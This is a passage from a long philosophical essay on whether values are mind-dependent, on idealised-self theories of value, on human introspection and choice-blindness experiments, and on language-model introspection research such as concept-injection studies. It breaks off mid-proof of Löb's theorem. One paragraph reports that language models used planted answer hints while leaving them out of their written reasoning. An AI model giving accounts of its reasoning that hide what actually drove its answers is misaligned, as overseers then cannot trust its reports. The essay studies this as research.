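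Blackburn adds that constructivists also let people be wrong about value, so Street must agree that something could be wrong even if we thought otherwise. If that led to scepticism, she would be a sceptic too. This is too quick, because Street's 2006 paper distinguishes truths that hold independently of a particular judgement from truths that hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Constructivists accept only the first kind. But the distinction also supports Blackburn's defence of quasi-realism, since Ben need only accept the first kind too. The dilemma then applies mainly to people who think the truth about value could lie beyond anything our sentiments would lead us to, and Blackburn agrees that it is a serious problem for them.

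Blackburn's method has a drawback. If a lion-like species learned to do philosophy, its members could be just as sure that killing another male's young is admirable, and count it as a success that evolution had taught them this. Blackburn would say they were wrong, and judging from our sentiments, we would agree, but they would say the same about us.

Berker has a different reason for thinking that Street's constructivism faces her own objections. Constructivism can explain why my judgements about my own reasons tend to be true, because their truth depends on my other judgements. But the truth of my judgements about your reasons depends on your judgements, so it is unclear why mine should match them. I could find out what you value and use constructivism to work out your reasons, but then I need to know that constructivism is true. Berker thinks we can defend it only by relying on our intuitions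 about reasons.

Street answers that constructivism follows from every possible set of values, so anyone could discover it. Guardo argues in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that Street can't consistently say this, because she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief. Her case against the tracking account depends on a preference for simple and clear explanations. Someone whose standards of belief lacked that preference would have no reason to accept her conclusion. Guardo points out that actual realists share the preference, so Street's argument may still work against them.

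Street accepts that constructivism also allows for an ideally coherent Caligula, who enjoys torturing people and would still endorse doing so after perfect reflection. On her view, he has every reason to torture them, and no revision of his values would correct a mistake. Many people find this hard to accept. If we want to say that his values, or ours, could be mistaken even after such reflection, we might define the standard by a better self than the one that reflection on our present values would produce.

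### What an improved self would want

Philosophers have described this better self in several ways. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests or attachments at stake, but is otherwise a normal person. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with divine command theories because both define morality in terms of someone's responses.

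Richard Brandt based his test on the agent's own desires rather than on an impartial observer. In 1979 he called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, which means considering all the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A man who longs for a title might stop wanting it after thinking hard enough about what titled people do all day. But a desire can also survive because it is stubborn, as many people who have tried to reason themselves out of a craving know.

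Peter Railton's 1986 version recognises that an informed person may need different things from an ignorant one. Someone who knows the way doesn't need a map, but would want a lost person to look for one. So he asks what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Street counts this view as antirealist, because a person's good would change if their attitudes changed enough.

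In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defined a person's reasons by what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, with no false beliefs and a coherent set of desires. He expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any situation. If Smith is right, Caligula is less rational than he seems. If fully rational people would disagree, then by Smith's account there are no reasons of the kind he was trying to define.

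Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to humanity in 2004, when he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected trouble in some cases, because the extrapolation might be unpredictable (which he called *spread*), contradict itself (*muddle*), or reach conclusions that would be very hard to explain to the people it started from (*distance*).

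Some everyday mistakes make these views attractive. Carlsmith describes a woman who is passionate about a cause but would lose interest if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Another person is about to spend $10,000 on a piano, but would give the money to prevent malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. A third accepts the same three claims as the man in the shop but, if he had to drop one, would drop the claim that nothing morally relevant separates the two children. On an idealising view, this can be the right revision for him, even if it would be the wrong one for Singer.

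### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles an antirealist to prefer the improved self. We check that a watch has a good battery because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in changing the battery. Similarly, a realist has reason to consult calm and informed people because they are more likely to notice what is valuable. But if our attitudes determine what is valuable, it is hard to see what is wrong with the ones we have.

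One reply compares value to colour. Even if colours depend on how things look to us, we say that a white wall under a red lamp only looks pink, and we judge its colour by how it looks in daylight. So a property can depend on some of our responses without depending on all of them. But people could have chosen a different standard light without making a mistake, and few would be satisfied to hear that the authority of their informed self is a similar convention.

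David Sobel gives a better answer. People want things under some idea of what those things are like, and that idea may be wrong. The man in Williams's example who mistakes petrol for gin doesn't want petrol. Correcting his belief lets us find out what he thinks of the drink actually in front of him, without assuming any independent truth about which drinks are good. Enoch replies in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who base value on our responses still need to justify privileging some responses over others.

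Sobel's answer works well for information, and it would cover Lonnie and the man with the piano. It doesn't obviously cover the other improvements that idealisers want, such as coherence, calmness or sympathy. An angry man may understand his situation perfectly well, so someone who asks him to wait until he is calm is already assuming that calm people judge better.

### No neutral way to choose the procedure

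Carlsmith extends the difficulty by asking how anyone could settle which improvements count. He notes that this would be no problem for a robot with a utility function written down inside it, because engineers could give it more information and check that the function stayed the same. But people have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which the procedure for improving them is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. On this view, an agent's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by checking whether it preserves them.

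Carlsmith first considers a procedure that anyone could identify without referring to the agent's attitudes. The most promising candidate is full information, but no human brain could hold all the relevant information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't understand its value. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being says this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious that he has missed or has become an alien.

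Information also leaves many choices open. A person might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned the same facts. Even someone who knew everything would have to decide how to weigh simple principles against judgements about particular cases. And if Hume is right that we can't derive what to want from the facts we know now, we can't derive it from more facts either.

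Perhaps the agent's actual attitudes can determine the right procedure for revising its values. A woman might say that she trusts calm reflection, long conversations and wide reading, so those should count for her. But people are often torn about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Telling them to resolve this by their favourite method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to take a vote on it. It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about reflection should overrule their other attitudes. If the woman found that her favourite method would lead her to stop loving her brother, she might sensibly reject the method, but she couldn't do so if her present trust in it had already determined that it was the right one.

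The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealised version of the agent would choose, but then we must decide which idealised version makes the choice. Carlsmith finds he can always imagine a more careful process to check the last one, with more copies of himself thinking for more years, and he sees no natural place to stop.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

Carlsmith thinks a procedure for revising values needs more to justify it than the approval of everyone who goes through it, because that approval is far too easy to achieve. Someone who could brainwash a person into valuing only paperclips could also make that person regard the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

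In his milder example, a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no false statements or errors of logic. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she will be glad she stayed away. She will approve of her choice either way, so her approval can't help her work out whether her improved self would have read the book.

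Bayes' rule shows that approval after the fact is weak evidence that a procedure is good. Suppose she thinks a procedure is equally likely to be good or corrupting. If good procedures leave people approving of them 95% of the time and corrupting ones do so 80% of the time, her later approval should raise the probability that the procedure is good only from 50% to about 54%. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, because it would lower the probability to 20%. So it makes sense to reject a procedure that people regret having gone through, but many corrupting procedures will pass this test. The calculation also assumes that there is already a fact about which procedures are good, which is what the idealiser was trying to define.

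An agent could change in small steps, taking each one only if it approves beforehand. This is safer than jumping to a vastly larger mind, because the agent still understands roughly what it is agreeing to each time. But small risks add up. If each step has a 1% chance of changing the agent in a way it would have rejected had it understood the change, the chance of getting through 100 steps without such a change is only about 37%.

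### Telling insight from manipulation

The altruist wants to know whether the novel would teach her something or merely manipulate her. One test is whether the same method could persuade people of any view. If a speaker's voice or a flashing pattern on a screen could make her believe in egoism one day and altruism the next, her change of heart would have nothing to do with the merits of either. Carlsmith thinks this test has some force but sees problems with it. People who love the town they grew up in would have loved a different town just as much had they grown up there, but few think they were manipulated into it. The test also misses manipulative methods that work for only one message. The novel may persuade her through something particular to egoism, such as how flattering it is.

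It might help to ask whether the book would still persuade her if she knew how it did so. Suppose she learns that it makes every generous character ridiculous, and that readers become egoists because they don't want to be laughed at. If she then stops finding egoism convincing, she has good grounds for calling the effect manipulation, because it depended on something she doesn't count as a reason. If she still finds egoism convincing, the book may have shown her something about her own generosity. The test relies on what she counts as a reason now, which a thorough enough manipulation would also change, so she should apply it before she reads the book, or ask a friend who hasn't read it.

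Realists about value can say that insight changes people's minds by showing them what is really valuable, while manipulation changes their minds in some way that has nothing to do with what is valuable. But in practice realists can't tell the two apart any more easily than anyone else, because the person will feel enlightened in both cases.

### Hoping for agreement, or doing without it

Idealisers can reply to Carlsmith that the details of the procedure may not matter, because any sensible procedure might lead a person to much the same values if it went on long enough, whatever they read first. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. But agreement would not be enough to vindicate the result, because every procedure might lead to the same mistake. If an idea were so seductive that everyone who thought for long enough came to accept it, all of a person's improved selves would agree about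 it even if it were wrong.

Another answer is to tolerate some vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Suppose that the man in the shop could end up as any of three improved selves, depending on the route he takes, and that they rank the ways he could use his spare money like this:

| Route | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
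| Reads Singer first | Give most of it | Give a tenth | Give nothing |
| Reads Singer's critics first | Give a tenth | Give most of it | Give nothing |
| Spends ten years caring for a sick parent first | Give a tenth | Give nothing | Give most of it |

All three would rather give a tenth than nothing, so giving nothing when he could give a tenth would be a mistake by his own standards. They disagree about whether giving most of it is better than giving nothing, and that question may have no right answer.

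This is a sensible way to treat disagreement among improved selves, and it is enough for many practical decisions, but the result depends on which selves are included. If we add one who has read the egoist novel and would rather give nothing than a tenth, the agreement disappears. To keep it, the man has to exclude the egoist, so he needs a reason to think that reading the novel is not an improvement. Tolerating vagueness helps with small differences between acceptable procedures, but he still needs another way to decide which ones are acceptable.

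Carlsmith responds by treating the improved self as an adviser rather than an authority. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere, watch other people's lives and think for as long as it likes. He trusts this ghost a great deal, partly because it is not much cleverer than he is, but he thinks he still has to decide whether to listen to it. A friend was distressed to think that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

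That seems right about the friend, and it fits Moran's point that a prediction about oneself doesn't replace a decision. But it weakens the idea that a revision can be mistaken. Carlsmith says some of these choices create a standard instead of conforming to one, and are in a sense infallible. Someone who anxiously asks whether he cares about the right things may feel this doesn't answer his question. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such choices differ from arbitrary ones.

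### What would settle the question

More research on evolution probably won't decide between realism and its rivals, since both can accept whatever biologists find. Realists would have a much stronger case if they could explain how truths about value came to affect our judgements, without first assuming some of those truths. It would also help them if philosophers agreed that nobody can give such an explanation for any of our basic ways of forming beliefs, because the lack of one would then be no special objection to realism. Street would have the better case if she could show that perception passes a fair test that value judgements fail. She tries to do that by contrasting the two defences of our ability to recognise objects, but Berker's example of a book of unknown origin is a reason to doubt that she succeeds.

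Evidence about where reflection leads would bear most directly on Smith's view. If people with all the facts and coherent desires still disagreed about what to do, his expectation that they would agree would be false. Their disagreement would be compatible with realism, since some of them could be wrong, and with Street's constructivism. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because human beings share a long evolutionary history and might agree only as a result of starting with similar attitudes. The evidence would be stronger if Darwin's imaginary hive bees, who he thought would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, came to reject that duty through their own reflection.

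No observation could show that calmness or sympathy is an improvement, because calling either one an improvement is itself a judgement about value. But the man in the shop can start revising before he settles everything. Nearly everyone in this debate would tell him to correct any false beliefs about aid first. They disagree about a man who knows all the facts, has imagined the distant child's life vividly, holds no conflicting values, and still doesn't care. A realist can say that he is missing something. Street would say that he has no reason to change unless something else he values gives him one. Her view and most versions of idealisation also make the answer depend on what he already values, which he may not know as well as he thinks.

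## How well agents know their own values

The man in the shop could be wrong about what he values, whether or not he values the right things. If he feels uneasy as he reaches for his wallet, he can probably notice that by attending to himself. He will find it harder to know whether he values the lives of distant children, because valuing something includes being disposed to act on it, and he may not know how he would act until he has the chance. He may also be certain that he judges the suit permissible but wrong about what caused that judgement. The best-known experiments on introspection mostly test whether people know such causes, although they are often cited as evidence that we don't know our feelings or values either.

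### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain what they did by picking a cause that seems plausible for that sort of behaviour. If that cause is the real one, the explanation is correct, but only because the person's theory of behaviour was right.

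Greene's example of shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings comes from one of their experiments. The 52 participants chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the rate of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

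Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed work that bears more directly on values. Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. No matter how the researchers asked, participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the others would make no difference, so the participants may have been relying on a common belief about helping instead of observing what had influenced them.

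In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions while believing they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions shifted towards the essays, but when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions. They could not report that their opinions had changed, and an agent that hasn't noticed a revision can't ask whether it was a good one.

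The evidence about feelings is less clear. Valins and Ray showed pictures of snakes to people who were afraid of snakes, and played them a steady beat that they were told was their own heartbeat. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others did, but they didn't say they were less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that their fear had changed and they had failed to report it. But people can act more boldly while being just as frightened, so the reports may have been accurate.

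Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose to study situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' explanations. Critics objected that they never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. One reanalysis found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

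The stockings experiment also provides little evidence about what shoppers value. All four pairs were the same, so nothing a shopper cared about could have favoured one. Even if a woman is wrong that she chose a pair for its knit, she may be right that she cares about knit, and she might well choose by knit if the pairs differed.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these switches immediately, and at most 26% when everything they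 said later is counted.

Some people justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*. It shows that a fluent and confident explanation may have nothing to do with the choice, though not that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

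Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Suppose a woman gave an 8 to the statement that governments should not monitor email to fight crime. When she turned back to that page, a hidden strip of glue had pulled away the original statement, and her 8 now stood beside the claim that governments should be allowed to do so. The experimenter asked her to read the new statement aloud and explain her answer.

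Each person faced two such reversals. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually saying they must have misread the form, and 69% left at least one uncorrected. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once, according to three raters who did not know what that position was.

People were more likely to correct a reversal if their rating was far from neutral, but they still missed about 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else, so people's general sense of how firm their convictions are seems to be a poor guide to which opinions they would stand by.

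A survey answer may not express a value, because the person may not be disposed to act on it. Hall and colleagues consider this reply and find it unappealing, since it would mean that half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That could still be true. Some people may also have seen merit in the reversed statement when they read it and made up their minds in Moran's sense, forming an opinion rather than misreporting an old one.

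### Whether the false answer lasts

The opinion changes in these experiments can outlast the session, so they may tell us something about lasting values. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reported two experiments, the first with 140 people, in which false beliefs about one's earlier answers led to lasting changes of opinion. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, participants returned about a week later. Their opinions were still different, and had changed most in those who had been free to justify the false answer at length.

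Asking why one holds a value may therefore change it. The woman who defends email surveillance because she thinks she endorsed it has heard no arguments but her own. If some of them are good, she has a reason for her new opinion, even though a trick led her to look for it. One way to test whether her opinion depends on those arguments would be to tell her about the trick. If she drops the opinion at once, it probably depended little on them.

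The effect varies in strength from place to place. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although a similar experiment in Sweden had found one. Detection rates also vary widely. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of altered answers. Because each person faced three alterations, 72% missed at least one, but that figure overstates how often people missed alterations.

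### Whether people really fail to notice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment on faces with 30 people and added a long interview about one of the switched choices. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and asked the person to go back in memory to the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked how the person had chosen, such as what they had looked at first and how they knew they had decided, but never why. Whenever the person started to justify the choice, the interviewer led them back to what they had done. After 17 to 45 minutes, the person turned the photograph over.

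People detected 80% of the switches after such an interview, compared with 33% without one. Many of these detections came only during later questioning. People objected as soon as they saw the photograph in 8 of the 25 interviewed cases and 5 of the 48 others. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been switched, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces.

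The interviews show that people can recover more of a past choice than they usually report. But to detect a switch, a person only has to remember which face they chose, and anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face is likely to remember it better. It would be more impressive if a guided interview led a shopper to realise she had favoured the stockings on the right because of their position.

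In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argued that many people notice when their choice has been switched but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which then presented the wrong photograph as their choice eight times. They objected to 56% of the switches. When the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84%. The ten people who had never objected identified the switches about as well as the rest. Nine of them had assumed that the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

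The researchers also measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, and found that they widened when a wrong photograph appeared, even when the person raised no objection. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, and the pupils of the 21 with usable recordings responded in the same way. But when participants in this experiment had not mentioned a switch at the time, they could identify it afterwards in only 29% of cases. Faces are hard to remember, and some of these people may not have known anything was wrong.

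These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they have chosen. They don't make people's explanations any more trustworthy, because someone who knowingly defends the wrong picture can sound as sincere as someone who has been fooled. It is unclear how far the results apply to Hall and colleagues' moral survey, where participants couldn't attribute the change to a faulty computer and few claimed afterwards to have sensed one. The researchers asked only those few to point out the reversed statements, so the survey doesn't show whether the others could have done so.

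### Reading one's own mind

Peter Carruthers explains errors like these by denying that people have a special faculty for observing their own attitudes. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel summarise his view in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. A woman judges whether her brother resents her from what he says and does. On Carruthers's account, she judges whether she resents him in much the same way, though she can also draw on her own inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. The inference is so quick that it seems to her like direct knowledge.

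Some philosophers think people have a faculty for detecting their own mental states. David Armstrong and William Lycan compared it to a sense that scans the mind, and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a dedicated mechanism for monitoring them. All four can accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own judgements and behaviour. A mechanism that detects what a person believes or wants need not detect what caused it, so people may observe their attitudes reliably but guess at the causes.

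Choice blindness is harder for them to explain, because the people in the moral survey seemed to be wrong about the attitude itself. Carruthers can say that a form with one's own marks on it is strong evidence of what one thinks. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that participants unconsciously reason that either the answers show their true attitudes or they made several large mistakes. People corrected only 12% of the altered answers in one of its experiments, which used a magic trick, but 41% in another, where they could more easily suspect a technical fault. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that people judge their own attitudes partly by how reliable the record seems.

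Participants also showed signs of knowledge that didn't come from the record. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they failed to notice the alteration, and Grassi and colleagues found that participants showed surprise. A defender of inner observation can say that participants faintly detected their real attitudes. Carruthers can reply that a vague memory or a feeling of unease is more evidence for the person to interpret.

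To decide between them, researchers would have to give an outside observer all the evidence that a person has, including their inner speech and feelings, and see whether the person still knew more. They can't do this with people, but they can come closer with an artificial neural network because they can record and change its internal states.

### Asking language models about themselves

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it could use information missing from the records. Singh and colleagues point out that the model might have simulated its own response. Similarly, a man can find out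 whether he would laugh at a joke by telling it to himself, which gives him an advantage over other people even though he hasn't observed his sense of humour.

Other experiments test something closer to values. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and that the models could then describe this tendency when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a problem. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported those weights accurately, and strong controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred the weights from the questions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training instead of inspecting themselves when asked. People may know some of their values this way too. Someone who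 says she cares more about quiet than space in a flat may just be repeating what she learned about herself years ago.

Some apparent successes at introspection turned out not to require it. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But Song and colleagues found that models could estimate other models' temperatures just as well as their own, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that the model relied on cues in the text that anyone could have used.

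In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that directly changed a model's internal state. A model represents a concept, such as bread, as a pattern of numerical activity. Lindsey recorded these patterns for 50 words, added them to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models during unrelated conversations, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

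Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented much of what they said about how the thought felt.

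Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own, and Lindsey could mislead it by altering that state.

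Several results from 2026 suggest that models' introspective abilities are easy to underestimate. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that Qwen-32B normally denies that anyone has injected a concept into it, even though its internal states show clear signs of detection, which fade in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Rivera and Africa, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found that a small amount of extra training enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the models' reports changed with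 the hidden states.

The strongest objection, from Singh and colleagues, is that a model could succeed in Lindsey's experiment by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that the change was internal. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody tampered with its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models had a separate answer for each case, they couldn't tell these trials from real injections.

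Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better, so the models may not have used any knowledge of their internal states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't show that models lack introspection. But a report that something is odd is much less useful to an agent than one that identifies which of its states has changed.

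Language models explain their answers no better than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which models tended to choose the first option after seeing example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. When researchers planted hints about the right answer, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

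### Testing knowledge of values

The evidence against self-knowledge is strongest for the causes of people's attitudes and choices. The man in the shop should have little confidence in his explanation of why distance seems to matter to him unless he has checked it by some means other than introspection. The experiments give him much less reason to doubt that he feels uneasy. They also don't settle whether he knows his final ends, because they mostly tested choices without consequences and opinions people may never have acted on.

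Researchers could adapt Binder's design to test this in people. They could ask participants to predict how they would divide £1,000 between themselves, a local hospital and a charity abroad. A close friend of each participant, and a stranger with a full record of the participant's past spending, would also predict the division. Some months later, the participants would receive the money and divide it. If they had predicted their own choices better than either observer, they would know something about their values that their behaviour had not revealed. The researchers would also need a group who made no prediction, because people may stick to what they have said, and defending an answer can change an opinion.

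A similar experiment could test whether people know what influenced their decisions. Half of the participants would see a photograph of a child before dividing the money, and the researchers would later ask them whether it had affected their decision. If participants given guided interviews like Petitmengin and colleagues' answered more accurately than people who guessed after only reading about the experiment, introspection would be giving them some access to the causes of their decisions.

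*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish that a language model introspects, and that researchers also need evidence of a shared causal process inside the model. To test whether a model can introspect on its values, researchers could train it to prioritize fairness over cost, then reverse that priority internally without changing the text it reads. If the model reported the new priority before making any choices, and could distinguish this change from a prompt telling it to care more about cost, its report would be hard to explain without introspection.

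## How far a limited agent can model and check itself

An agent that could report each of its values accurately would still need time to examine them all. Wide reflective equilibrium covers everything an agent believes, and no brain could hold full information. A bounded agent therefore has to rely on partial checks, which can miss things.

### Deciding when to stop

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in the 1950s for the way people choose with limited information, time and computing power. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that real agents can't work out the best plan over all possible futures, so they look for one that seems adequate. Simon called this *satisficing*, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Suppose the man in the shop decides to support any charity with independent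 evidence that it saves lives. If each charity takes an hour to investigate and one in four passes, he can expect to find one in about four hours. To find the best charity in the world, he would have to investigate them all.

He might wonder whether four hours is the right amount of time. To work that out, he would have to estimate how much better a charity he would find by searching for longer, and the estimate also takes time. He could then ask how long to spend on the estimate, and so on. If he had to answer each new question before returning to the previous one, he would never investigate a charity. He can stop the regress only with a rule he hasn't fully justified, such as giving one evening to any decision about money.

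People can judge such rules by how well they worked over many decisions, but this is easier for shopping than for values. A woman who stops questioning her loyalty to her family after one evening will never find out whether a second evening would have changed her mind.

### The cost of consistency

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used a simple calculation to show how much work it can take to check beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of propositions. Two propositions need four rows, and each further proposition doubles the number. People have far more than 138 beliefs, but even 138 independent propositions need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ rows a second would take about 10¹⁶ years, which is nearly a million times the age of the universe.

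This is a worst case, and other methods often do much better. A program that detects that two of the propositions can't both be true can skip a quarter of the rows. Most beliefs also have little to do with one another, so a person can check their views on taxation without considering their views on jazz.

Checking beliefs in separate groups misses contradictions between the groups. The man in the shop may have held his three claims for years because he thought about rescue when he imagined ponds and about money when he bought clothes. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent must draw some of the useful consequences of its beliefs but need not draw them all. On that view, the man was not irrational to miss the conflict, but he would be irrational if he noticed it and didn't care.

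### A model inside the thing it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, and can hold the whole game in his mind without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. To model that world in every detail, she would have to include a complete model of herself, which would need to be as big as she is. Suppose her memory holds a million bits and she sets aside half of them for a self-model. That half would have to describe all million bits, including its own. Unless the contents are repetitive enough to compress, she has to leave something out.

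A limited agent may still be able to store a complete description of the rules it runs on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds on the logician Stephen Kleene's result that a program can be written to recover its own full text. The program has an active part and a description of that part, and it uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. An English equivalent is "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: 'Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:'". Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have this complete access to themselves.

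An agent that knows its own rules may still not know what they will lead it to do. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) sketches a proof that no general method can always predict a decision faster than the agent can make it. If such a method existed, someone could build an agent that used it to predict its own choice and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision process is less efficient than going through it.

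The argument doesn't show that every decision is hard to predict. For years, Lloyd studied the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that he might order anything, while his wife knew that he would have the chiles rellenos. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues more generally that limits on self-prediction can't stop one agent from predicting another. So an agent that wants to know how it will act on a new value may learn more from a friend than from more introspection.

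Agents also have trouble knowing how far to trust their own forecasts. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that a consistent reasoner can't, in general, calculate how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate in chaotic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses chance to avoid contradictions in self-prediction. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. If a machine asks what it will do and then does the opposite, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. However, agents that reason this way need unlimited computing power.

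### Löb's theorem

If an agent reasons within a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, it can't prove within that system that its reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. This follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives the theorem in this form: if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

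The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose that the system has proved that P is true if it is provable. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, because it can check its own proofs.
2. S and the fact that S is provable together imply P, so P is provable too.
3. If P is provable, then P is true.
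4. So if S is provable, then P is true. But that is what S means, so the system has now proved S.
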